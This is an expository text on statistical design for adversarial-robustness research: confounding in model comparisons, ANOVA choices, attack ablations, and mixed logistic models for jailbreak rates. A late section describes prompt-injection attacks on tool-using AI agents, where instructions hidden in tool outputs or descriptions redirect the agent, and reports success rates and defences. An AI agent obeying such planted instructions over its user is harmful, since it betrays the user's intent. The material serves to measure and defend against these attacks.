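With ρ = 0.5 and 20 runs, the variance of the mean is 0.525σ², no better than with two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found something similar in practice. However many runs they used, changing only the starting weights never gave a more precise estimate than about two runs in which everything varied, including the tuning. They recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible in every run, which requires no extra training unless it includes the tuning.

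In a factorial experiment, the effects of some of these shared choices cancel when two architectures are compared. If both learn from the same training images, an unusually helpful set of images may raise both scores and leave the difference unchanged. Any advantage that the images or settings give to one architecture over the other remains in the difference. Kunhardt and colleagues' 20 runs per cell give a very good measure of the effect of new starting weights, but all of them used the same training settings, so they cannot show whether the architectures would keep their order under other settings.

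## Comparisons of existing models

Most claims that one architecture is more robust than another come from models that other people trained and published. A researcher downloads the weights, attacks every model in the same way and compares the scores. This takes far less computation than training a network for every combination of factors, so the researcher can study much larger models. But each team chooses its own model size, training data and augmentation (the random alteration of training images), so a transformer from one team and a convolutional network from another usually differ in more than architecture.

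### A pretraining effect that looks like an architecture effect

Suppose a researcher downloads 20 models, some trained on a small set of images and others on a large one. The table gives invented mean robust accuracies in per cent.

| | Small pretraining set | Large pretraining set | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 30 (8 models) | 40 (2 models) | 32 |
| Transformer | 30 (2 models) | 40 (8 models) | 38 |

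Architecture has no effect in either column, but the transformers score 6 points higher on average. Pretraining on the large set adds 10 points, and 80% of the transformers had it, compared with 20% of the convolutional networks. This difference in pretraining produces the whole gap of 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points. Downloading more models in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

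### Unequal and empty cells

ANOVA can adjust for pretraining if the researcher has recorded it, but when cell sizes are unequal, the result depends on how the software makes the adjustment. Architecture and pretraining overlap here, and some software defaults to Type I sums of squares, which assigns the variation they share to whichever factor the researcher lists first.

| Sum of squares | Architecture listed first | Pretraining listed first |
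|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 180 | 0 |
| Pretraining | 320 | 500 |

Type II adjusts each main effect for the other, so the order doesn't matter. It gives 0 for architecture and 320 for pretraining, and assigns the shared 180 to neither. Type III also adjusts each main effect for the interaction. Types II and III agree in this example, but they can differ when there is an interaction. Here is a second invented collection:

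| | Small pretraining set | Large pretraining set |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 30 (12 models) | 36 (2 models) |
| Transformer | 26 (4 models) | 44 (2 models) |
| Difference | −4 | +8 |

| | Question about architecture | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Type I, architecture first | Do the two groups' averages differ, ignoring pretraining? | +1.1 |
| Type II | Do they differ at equal pretraining, if the gap is the same in both columns? | −1.0 |
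| Type III | Is the plain average of the two gaps different from zero? | +2.0 |

Type II gives more weight to gaps estimated from more models. The weight of a column with n₁ and n₂ models is n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), which is 3 for the small set and 1 for the large set. The estimate is therefore (3 × (−4) + 8)/4 = −1. Type II is more powerful if there is no interaction. With an interaction this large, the researcher should report the two simple effects instead.

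R's basic anova function uses Type I sums of squares and SPSS uses Type III by default, so two people can get different answers from the same data. In R, Type III tests of main effects are also incorrect unless the user changes the default factor coding to one that sums to zero.

Empty cells are a worse problem, because estimating the interaction requires all four cells. If the four transformers with small pretraining were missing, a model without an interaction would add the 8-point lead from the other column and predict 30 + 8 = 38% for their cell. The true figure is 26%, but the remaining data would not reveal the error. If the two convolutional networks with large pretraining were also missing, architecture and pretraining would always vary together, and no analysis could separate their effects.

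### Fourteen models from three families

Published models also come in families that share most of their design. Juraev and colleagues attacked 14 pretrained ImageNet models, of which eight were VGGs, three were Inception networks and three were MobileNets. These models are nested within their families. If family accounts for 80% of the variation between models, their average is about as precise as the average of 2.9 unrelated models.

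The problem is greatest for a feature that differs only between families. If two of the three families have it, the comparison has one degree of freedom (three families minus two group means). A t test at the 5% level then requires a difference of 12.7 standard errors. Treating the 14 models as independent would lower the threshold to 2.2, but it would count eight versions of VGG as eight separate pieces of evidence.

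Comparisons within a model family can be better. The VGG models come in four depths, each with and without batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. This makes a small factorial design with one model per cell. Juraev and colleagues found a higher attack success rate with batch normalisation under all three attacks, by 3.9 points for FGSM, 0.6 for PGD and 1.8 for C&W. Training was not repeated, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

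Juraev and colleagues' explanation for the MobileNets has much less support. Version 2 had an average ASR of 97.6%, and the small and large models of version 3 had 92.3% and 91.1%. They attribute the lower rates to three changes in version 3: a module that emphasises informative features, a different activation function (the rule that sets a unit's output) and improved normalisation. All three changes arrived together, so comparing the two versions can't show which of them mattered.

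### Transformers against convolutional networks

Several teams compared vision transformers with convolutional networks and reached different conclusions. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found transformers just as vulnerable to white-box attacks, while *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found them more robust.

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, also found transformers more robust, but warned that public models make it "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors". Their results allow a partial check on pretraining. These are the ASRs under PGD at a budget of 0.3/255:

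| | ImageNet only | Extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 68.3% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 86.3% | 90.2% |

The transformer leads in both columns, so extra pretraining alone doesn't explain its advantage. Its size might explain it, since ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters.

Benz and colleagues also reported that the ranking can reverse at very small budgets. At 0.1/255, the ASR under PGD was 41.1% for Mixer-L/16, an MLP-Mixer, and 35.8% for ResNet-50. But their ASR includes images that the model misclassified before the attack, which were 20% of the total for Mixer-L/16 and 7% for ResNet-50. Among images classified correctly before the attack, the rates are about 26% for Mixer-L/16 and 31% for ResNet-50, so this reversal disappears.

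In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared transformers and ResNets of several sizes at three levels of pretraining. They attacked 1,000 images with single-step FGSM and eight-step PGD at a budget of one grey level (1/255).

| Pretraining images | More robust under FGSM | More robust under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | Transformers | Transformers, by more |
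| 12.8 million | ResNets | Transformers |
| 300 million | Mostly the larger models | Larger models, with little gain above 300 million parameters |

With the medium-sized set, which architecture is more robust depends on the attack. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that a single FGSM step is more effective against a transformer because its first layer processes whole patches. The PGD ranking is the better guide to white-box robustness, because PGD found more of the changes that fool each model. In a controlled training experiment, Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal between FGSM and AutoAttack.

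This study crossed architecture with pretraining, which made it more informative than most studies of its time. However, one team had trained all the transformers and another all the ResNets, so architecture is still confounded with each team's training methods.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, criticised earlier studies for comparing small convolutional networks with large transformers and training the two differently. They trained two models of similar size and clean accuracy, ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S. With ordinary training, DeiT-S was slightly more accurate under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 0.001 (22.1% against 17.8%), and both models had zero accuracy at 4/255.

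After adversarial training, DeiT-S had 35.5% accuracy under attack at 4/255, compared with 26.4% for ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues closed this gap by replacing ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother function used in transformers, which raised its accuracy to 35.5%. The architectural difference responsible was therefore the activation function, not attention. Equal training is also hard to define, because a recipe that suits one model can harm the other. Training DeiT-S with the ResNet's recipe cut its accuracy under PGD from 40.3% to 31.9%, while ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser.

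Differences in augmentation explained the accuracy gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 under attacks that paste small textured patches onto an image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when trained with two of DeiT-S's augmentation methods.

Tang and colleagues also attributed the contradictory findings to unfair settings, but concluded that transformers are more robust to attacks even when the models' training is aligned. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because transformers also had a small lead after ordinary training in Bai and colleagues' study, and the ResNet tied with them after adversarial training only after it was changed.

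Later reviews mostly agree with Bai and colleagues. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) says that early claims often rested on comparisons of large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2022 study that also found transformers are not necessarily more robust under standard training, and a 2024 study that made them more robust than convolutional networks by changing the training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein took a more useful approach: they applied one adversarial training scheme to several architectures and plotted robust accuracy against model size.

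Recent models show why size and training matter so much. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers to study whether robust models categorise images as people do:

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Training recipe | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 45 | Shorter, SGD | 42.2% |
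| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 87 | 300 passes, AdamW | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 198 | 300 passes, AdamW | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 | 300 passes, AdamW | 62.3% |

The transformers average 5 points more than the convolutional networks, but the two convolutional networks differ from each other by 18 points. The two large models with similar training differ by only 2.2 points, which is about one standard error with 1,000 test images if the outcomes are independent.

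### Seven models on medical images

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* has many more cells. It used four medical datasets, seven attacks, five budgets, four convolutional networks and three transformers. Within each family, every model served as both source and target. This gives 4 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 2,240 cells for the convolutional networks and 4 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,260 for the transformers, or 3,500 in all. The study reports one result per cell, with no replicates.

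Its main finding is that ASR barely correlates with three measures of how much an attack alters an image. The strongest correlation was −0.17, for convolutional networks. But distortion depends mostly on the budget, so the weak correlations largely reflect the fact that ASR hardly changed with the budget. The study also measured distortion once per attack and reused the value for every target, so the 3,500 rows contain at most 980 distinct values.

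The curves may be flat because the models were already making errors before any attack. The models had ImageNet weights, and the researchers did not fine-tune them on medical images. ImageNet has no categories for types of skin lesion, so the models may have misclassified most images from the start, and this study's ASR counts every wrong answer as a successful attack.

The black-box results fit this explanation. Six of the seven attacks had nearly the same average ASR, between 80.5% and 81.4%. ResNet-50 had an ASR of 72.0 to 73.5% whichever model the attack came from, and Inception-v3 had 81.2 to 82.4%. Rates that depend on the target but hardly on the attack, source or budget look more like ordinary error rates than successful transfers. The seventh attack, which combines several models, averaged 92.3%, but it used gradients from every model in the family, apparently including the target.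 Each model's clean accuracy would show whether the rates are mostly ordinary errors. If it was low, the transformers' higher ASR may be weak evidence about their robustness.

Within a family, all five factors (dataset, attack, budget, source and target) are crossed, so an ANOVA could test the lower-order interactions for these particular models, using the five-way interaction as the error term. It could show, for example, whether the best attack depends on the dataset.

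For claims about transformers and convolutional networks in general, the experimental units are the seven models. The test of the difference between families then has five error degrees of freedom, and the test of the interaction between family and dataset has 15. That interaction looks large, since black-box attacks on chest X-rays had an attack success rate of 52.8% against convolutional networks and 100% against transformers. However, each X-ray can show several conditions, so "misclassified" may mean something different for that dataset.

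The design can't test whether attacks transfer between families, because no attack was tested on a model from a different family than its source. The interaction between source and target family may be important. In Benz and colleagues' experiments, attacks computed on ViT-B/16 had an ASR of 84.7% against a larger transformer and 31.7% against ResNet-50.

### Whether data and model size varied independently

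In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size.

These figures come from separate fits, and larger models tend to learn from more data. The correlation between the two was 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together:

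ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

The effect of data falls from 3.16 points to 0.46. In this collection, models with ten times as much data were about 1.6 times as large on average, which adds 0.216 to log₁₀(parameters). That difference in size accounts for 12.53 × 0.216 = 2.7 points of the reduction. The remaining 0.46 could easily be chance, since its standard error is roughly 0.7 if models typically lie 5 points from the fitted line.

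The correlation of 0.59 between dataset size and model size is low enough to separate their effects, but dataset size is still confounded with training method. The nine supervised models, which learned from labelled images, used at most 14 million images each, while the contrastive models, which learned to match images with text, used at least 400 million. Average ASR was 34.3% for the supervised models and 27.9% for the contrastive ones, but this difference could be due to either the training method or the amount of data.

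Comparisons within families avoid some of this confounding. The four DINOv2 models were trained on the same 142 million images, and the larger ones were more robust. This may not be true of other families. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that larger DINOv2 models were more robust to ordinary image changes than smaller ones, but larger CLIP models were generally less robust. If the effect of size on adversarial robustness also depends on family, 12.5 points is an average that may not apply to any one family.

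Zimmerli and colleagues' attacks also differ from those in most robustness studies. They include random colour changes, geometric overlays and artistic versions of objects. They have no fixed budget and don't use the model's gradients. The results therefore don't show that larger models resist PGD or AutoAttack better.

### What a leaderboard holds fixed

RobustBench removes differences in evaluation, a major source of confounding. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on every model with a fixed perturbation budget for each dataset, and list a lower score if another attack produces one. Croce and colleagues also exclude models that behave randomly, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features can make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness.

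The leaderboard doesn't standardise training. In April 2026 it had 99 entries for CIFAR-10. Entries with the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture ranged from 0% to 67.73% robust accuracy, nearly the range of the whole list. The top entry, at 73.71%, used a much larger WideResNet and 300 million synthetic training images. No entry came from a paper later than 2024, so the list may not have included the best models of 2026.

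The only transformers on the list were three XCiT models from a single paper, with scores between 56.1% and 57.6%. Their 16-point gap to the top entry is weak evidence about transformers, because no synthetic images are listed for any of them. An ANOVA of architecture and training data on this list would have many empty cells.

The entries aren't independent either. Reznik and colleagues wanted models unrelated to the ones they had used to create their test images, and had to exclude seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet entries because they were the same models, smaller variants of them, or models built on the same weights.

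Entries from one paper make better comparisons. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) supplied versions of WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra data, and RobustBench lists them for both CIFAR datasets:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra data | 57.1% | 30.0% |
| With extra data | 65.9% | 36.9% |
| Gain in points | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Relative gain | 15% | 23% |

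Extra data helped on both datasets. It is unclear which dataset benefited more, because the gain is larger in points on CIFAR-10 but larger in relative terms on CIFAR-100. Each cell also has only one training run. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 1.9-point interaction has a standard error of 1 point, so the interaction could be due to chance.

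## Experiments that vary the attack on fixed models

An experimenter who can't retrain a model can still choose how to attack it. Running two attacks on the same model with the same inputs and budget isolates the effect of changing the attack. This works even for a deployed system whose weights and training are secret. Repeating the comparison on several models can show that attack and model interact, meaning that the effect of changing the attack depends on the model. It can't show why, because the models may differ in architecture, data and training all at once.

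### Attacks built from interchangeable parts

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2023), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues took eight known attacks apart and treated the parts as factors:

| Part | What it does | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Sets the quantity the attack tries to raise | 4 |
| Saliency map | Picks out which input values are worth changing | 3 |
| Norm | Measures the size of the change | 3 |
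| Optimiser | Decides how to move at each step | 4 |
| Random start | Begins from a randomly altered input, or not | 2 |
| Change of variables | Rewrites the input so that it can't leave its valid range, or not | 2 |

Taking every combination gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new. The researchers ran the attacks against ordinary and adversarially trained models on seven datasets, including network traffic, malware and small images.

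Sheatsley and colleagues plotted model accuracy against budget for each of 576 attacks. The lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget forms an envelope under all the curves, and an attack's score is the area between its own curve and the envelope. This area is a better response variable than the budget needed to reach a single accuracy threshold. When they ranked attacks by the budget needed to push accuracy on handwritten digits below 1%, DeepFool and FAB counted as failures because neither got below 1%, even though both removed nearly all of the accuracy at a tiny budget.

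No attack was best at every budget, and the rankings depended heavily on the model. Under one ℓ2 threat model, the ten best attacks on the ordinary digit classifier had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one, worse than the median of about 288 expected for ten attacks picked at random. The rankings also depended on the dataset. Under ℓ∞, the ranking for digits almost perfectly matched the one for pictures of clothing, but the CIFAR-10 ranking resembled no other.

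To find out which parts of an attack mattered, the researchers ran 1,690 tests of simple effects, such as whether one loss beats another on CIFAR-10. After they lowered the significance threshold to account for the number of tests, 1,536 results were significant. A change of variables made attacks worse in all 86 significant tests that involved it, while a random start helped in 51 of 83.

The p-values are far too small. One comparison of two optimisers on the digits has p < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of what the software could store. Only 576/4 = 144 pairs of attacks differ solely in which of these two optimisers they use. Even if all 144 pairs had favoured the same optimiser, the Wilcoxon test would have given a p-value of about 10⁻⁴³. The test must therefore have counted the same attacks many times, probably because the researchers scored each attack in repeated trials and under many definitions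 of the budget.

The effect sizes are more useful. In 334 of the 1,690 comparisons, the share of pairs that favoured one part over another differed by at least 10 percentage points between ordinary and adversarially trained models. The largest shift was on CIFAR-10, where the cross-entropy loss beat another loss in about 51% of pairs on the ordinary model and 96% on the adversarially trained one. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest this happened because adversarial training had used the same cross-entropy loss to make its examples.

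### AutoAttack with parts removed

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, asked which parts of AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, account for its success. They attacked four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images. The table gives the cumulative attack success rate (ASR) among all images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, without the optional settings described below.

| Model | First attack (APGD) | + targeted APGD | + FAB | + Square |
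|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12 (transformer) | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Sparse ResNet-18 | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% |

Square, an attack that changes random square regions of the image and needs no gradients, accounts for about half of the queries on three of the four models but doesn't lower their robust accuracy any further. Dropping it would save time, but would overstate the fourth model's robust accuracy by 10.9 points. That model's defence works by making its gradients misleading, so attacks that follow gradients miss many of its weaknesses.

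AutoAttack runs its attacks in a fixed order on the surviving images, so FAB's column shows only that it succeeded on almost no images that the two versions of APGD had missed. FAB might do well alone, and if it ran first, it might be credited with successes now credited to APGD.

Melis and colleagues did fully cross two other parts of the attack, a random start and averaging the loss over random transformations of the image. On the first three models, these settings changed the attack success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, or three images. On the fourth, they changed it by up to 1.4 points after one attack and up to 0.5 after all four attacks. The experiments used a single random seed, so differences this small may be due to chance.

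### Unequal effort and faulty code

An attack that stops too early or contains a mistake makes a model look more robust than it is. There is no reason to expect this error to be the same for every model, so it can change their ranking. Suppose two models both have a true robust accuracy of 50%. An attack with 20 steps finds every possible error on the first model but only four-fifths of them on the second, whose gradients are less useful to the attack. The models then score 50% and 60%, and the attack alone causes the 10-point gap. Running more steps until each model's score stops falling would reveal the problem.

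Cinà and colleagues list several ways in which published comparisons give some attacks more computation than others. Some attacks restart internally, and others search for their best settings on every image, which uses many more queries than the stated number of steps suggests. Their benchmark framework counts every forward and backward pass through the network and allows each attack the same number. It also keeps the best perturbation each attack finds, whereas many libraries return the last one.

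Differences in how attacks are coded can also distort comparisons. *AttackBench* (2024) tested 102 attacks and found five programming errors. The large gap between two libraries' versions of APGD came partly from less visible choices, such as the loss and the number of restarts. Two papers that each attack their own model with "APGD" may therefore differ as much in the attack as in the model.

The framework scores attacks much as Sheatsley and colleagues did, by the area between an attack's curve and the best curve known for that model. It then ranks the attacks by their average score over nine networks. That average is a main effect, so it can hide an interaction like the one between Square and the sparse ResNet-18. To test a particular model, an experimenter needs the scores for similar models.

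### Yes-or-no outcomes

An attack on a language model usually either succeeds or fails, and researchers seldom analyse these results statistically. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) found that only about 5% of the papers it reviewed on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) tested whether success rates differed by more than chance would explain.

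Ordinary ANOVA suits single outcomes badly. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0099 at 1%, a 25-fold difference. A model that adds effects in percentage points can also predict rates below 0 or above 100%. Logistic models avoid both problems by working with odds, p/(1 − p), and adding effects to their logarithm:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ

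As in the two-way ANOVA, αᵢ is the effect of the model under attack, βⱼ is the effect of the attack, and γᵢⱼ is their interaction. Any value of the log odds converts to a predicted rate between 0 and 100%.

The change of scale also changes what counts as an interaction. In this invented example, a stronger attack raises both models' rates:

| | Weak attack | Strong attack | Difference | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
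|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.00 | (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25 |
| Model 2 | 50% | 69.2% | 19.2 points | 1.38 | (0.692/0.308) / (0.5/0.5) = 2.25 |

The stronger attack does more harm to Model 2 in percentage points, but more harm to Model 1 as a ratio of success rates. Its effect on the odds is the same for both models, so an analysis with a logistic model would correctly find no interaction, even with enormous samples. All three descriptions are correct. People who have to deal with successful attacks care about percentage points, since 19 extra successes per hundred attempts are worse than 10. The odds scale is better for testing because its effects don't automatically shrink near 0 and 100%. Researchers can fit the logistic model and then convert its predictions back into percentages, so that readers see both.

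The choice of scale matters less when the models start from similar rates. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the PAIR attack, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. With one set of rewriting instructions, going from one round to three raised the ASR from 19% to 53% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 28% to 61% on Qwen3-0.6B. The gains are 34 and 33 points, and the odds ratios are 4.8 and 4.0, so there is little sign of an interaction on either scale.

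### Random effects for prompts

Experimenters normally try the same prompts on every model, and some prompts are much more likely to succeed than others. A mixed-effects logistic model adds a term uₖ for prompt k to the formula above and treats these terms as draws from a normal distribution. If people rate the replies, it also adds a random term for each rater.

Attack success can vary widely between prompts. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted such a model to attacks on systems that accept both text and images, and estimated a standard deviation between prompts of 1.92 on the log-odds scale. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time with a typical prompt would succeed 3.5% of the time with a prompt one standard deviation harder, and 63% of the time with one that much easier. Raters varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.66. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*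 (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to eight model releases and found similar standard deviations, 1.52 for prompts and 0.60 for raters.

With so much variation, the rate for a typical prompt differs from the average rate over all prompts. In the example, the average would be about 28%, because easy prompts raise it more than hard ones lower it. A paper should state which of the two it reports.

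NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) compares simple averages with mixed models for scoring AI systems. It separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns a wider population of similar questions, as the trade publication Executive Gov explains. Clark made the same distinction between the words in an experiment and words in general. NIST notes that evaluators who report a plain average often don't say which accuracy they mean. A mixed model also estimates how difficult each question is and how much of the variation comes from the questions.

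A random term for each prompt is often not enough, because a prompt's effect may differ between models. *Alignment Drift* reports that every interaction between model and modality (text alone, or text with an image) was highly significant. Its statistical model had random terms only for prompts and raters. It had no model-by-prompt term, the counterpart of the model-by-image term for classifiers, so its p-values may be too small.

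Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, left out a similar term in an experiment on people. They showed 25 participants nine types of image, most of them synthesised to keep a chosen unit of a network active, and asked which of 12 categories each image belonged to. Their logistic model had random effects for participants and categories, but none for individual images. They ran an overall test and then eight planned comparisons, with a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Images made from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise than those from ordinary networks, by 36.6 standard errors. That difference would hold under almost any allowance for variation among the 60 images of each type. Some smaller differences, of 4.7 and 4.9 standard errors, are less secure.

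### One text in two places

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a calendar or a payment system. In a prompt-injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of its user's. The attacker can put them in a tool's output, which the agent reads after using the tool, or in the tool's description, which it reads beforehand. Most tests put the instructions in only one of these places.

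Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested both. They took 13 language models from six providers and four suites of tasks (banking, Slack messages, travel and office work) from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. Each test case paired a user's task with an attacker's goal. The researchers ran every case twice, with exactly the same text in the tool's output or in its description. Software checked from the agent's actions whether the attack had worked. Here are five of the models and the overall average, with each suite weighted equally:

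| | ASR, text in output | ASR, text in description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Average of all 13 | 37.5% | 31.5% |

The main effect of placement is only 6 points, but it averages large effects in opposite directions. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order when the text moved (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on half the pairs on average, so a model's rank in one test barely predicted its rank in the other. The share of pairs that changed order ranged from 38.5% for travel to 57.7% for office work.

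To test the interaction, Sakib and colleagues fitted two logistic models to all 6,830 attempts. Both included effects for the language model, the placement, the suite and the attacker's goal. The second also let the effect of placement differ between language models, which added 12 parameters. The likelihood-ratio statistic, twice the gain in log-likelihood, was 1036.4 on 12 degrees of freedom, compared with around 12 expected without an interaction. The p-value is about 3 × 10⁻²¹⁴.

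The effect of a defence also depended on where the attack was placed. On the banking tasks, with three of the models, repeating the user's request lowered the ASR for attacks in tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, while the ASR for attacks in descriptions went from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withholds tools from the agent stopped every attack of both kinds, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

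### How well the interaction holds up

The likelihood-ratio test assumes that the 6,830 attempts are independent after adjusting for each goal's average difficulty, but they aren't. The case counts are consistent with a design in which each of 35 attacker goals was combined with several user tasks and tried on every language model. Sakib and colleagues found that language models differed in which goals succeeded, and that these differences were larger than the interaction with placement, yet their test has no term for them.

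On average, 6,830/(13 × 2 × 35) = 7.5 attempts share a language model, a placement and a goal. As a rough bound, if such attempts always had the same outcome, the interaction statistic would fall to about 1036.4/7.5 = 138, which is still far above the 5% threshold of 21.

A stricter check treats the four suites as the sample. Subtracting one ASR from the other for each model in each suite gives 52 gaps. In a two-way ANOVA of the published gaps, with language model and suite as factors, the effect of language model has F = 12.8 on 12 and 36 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 10⁻⁹). The interaction is therefore real for these models, though the evidence is much weaker than the original p-value suggests.

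None of the 403 attacks on GPT-5.4 through tool outputs succeeded, so the estimated odds of success are zero and an ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate of the log-odds for that cell. The software moves the parameter towards minus infinity until it stops, then reports a huge standard error. The likelihood-ratio statistic can still be computed, but its usual reference distribution is less reliable.

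One solution is to fit a penalised or Bayesian model that treats extreme values as unlikely in advance. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), for example, studied jailbreaks with a Bayesian mixed model. The prior for each fixed effect was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, which keeps estimates finite even when a cell has no successes. Another is to check whether the result depends on the problematic model. The ANOVA of the gaps still gives F = 4.6 on 10 and 30 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.0006) without GPT-5.4 and the most extreme model, Gemini-3-Flash.

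The count of 35 reversals needs more caution. It gives small and large changes of order the same weight. For example, it includes Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small, which were 0.2 points apart with the text in the output. In 18 of the 35 pairs, the models were at least 10 points apart in both tests, and Gemini-3-Flash was in ten of those 18. Sakib and colleagues also ran 403 cases on five of the models and 175 on the other eight, so many pairs compare models on different tasks. This seems to matter little, because 16 of the 38 pairs with equal numbers of cases (42%) changed order.

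The interval from 39.7% to 52.6% comes from resampling the test cases, so it applies only to these 13 models. An interval for language models in general has to treat the models as the sample. Leaving out one model at a time, as in the study of deepfake detectors, gives a standard error of about 14 points and an interval from roughly 18% to 72%. Even that may be too narrow, since five of the 13 models came from OpenAI.

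Sakib and colleagues also found that taking the worse placement for each model and suite raised the average ASR by 9.1 points over testing outputs alone. They give two intervals for this increase, and the same choice explains the difference. Resampling whole models gives 1.6 to 21.1 points, while an interval in their appendix, apparently based on the 52 separate results, is 4.4 to 14.3. The wider interval is the right one for conclusions about models in general. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the increase is only 2.1 points, and some of that is bound to be noise, because the larger of two noisy rates tends to be too high.

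The placement that worked better against a model was fairly predictable. Choosing the one that had worked better in the other three suites was right in 76.9% of cases. Always choosing the tool output would have been right in 60 to 65% of cases, depending on how one counts ties.

The experiment's main limitation is that it used only one attack text. Its wording may happen to suit one placement for some models, and another text might give a different ranking. The researchers removed parts of the text and found that attacks through descriptions still worked, but they didn't repeat this test for outputs. Crossing several texts with both placements would show whether the ranking depends on the text.

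Their small replication with different tools also gives some reason for doubt. Gemini-3-Flash was again more vulnerable through descriptions and GPT-4.1 through outputs. But Llama-3.3-70B, which was more vulnerable through outputs in the main experiment, had an ASR of 25% for outputs and 75% for descriptions. These figures are very uncertain, since they come from four scenarios with five repetitions of each, though they suggest that whether a model is more vulnerable through descriptions or outputs can depend on the setting.

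### Errors by automated judges

Software can check whether an agent made a payment, but deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful is harder, and researchers usually use another language model as a judge. If the judge makes more mistakes with one model's replies than with another's, the two models can appear to differ in robustness when they don't.

Let α be the true success rate, t the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly calls harmful. The reported rate is then tα + f(1 − α). Suppose that attacks on two models both succeed 10% of the time and that the judge catches 80% of harmful replies from either:

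| | f | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5% |
| Model 2 | 25% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30.5% |

The 18-point gap comes entirely from the judge. More prompts would only make it look more certain.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judges' errors against 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under five attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. When the attacker simply asked the harmful question, one judge correctly classified 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Judge error can therefore create a false interaction between attack and model as well as a false main effect.

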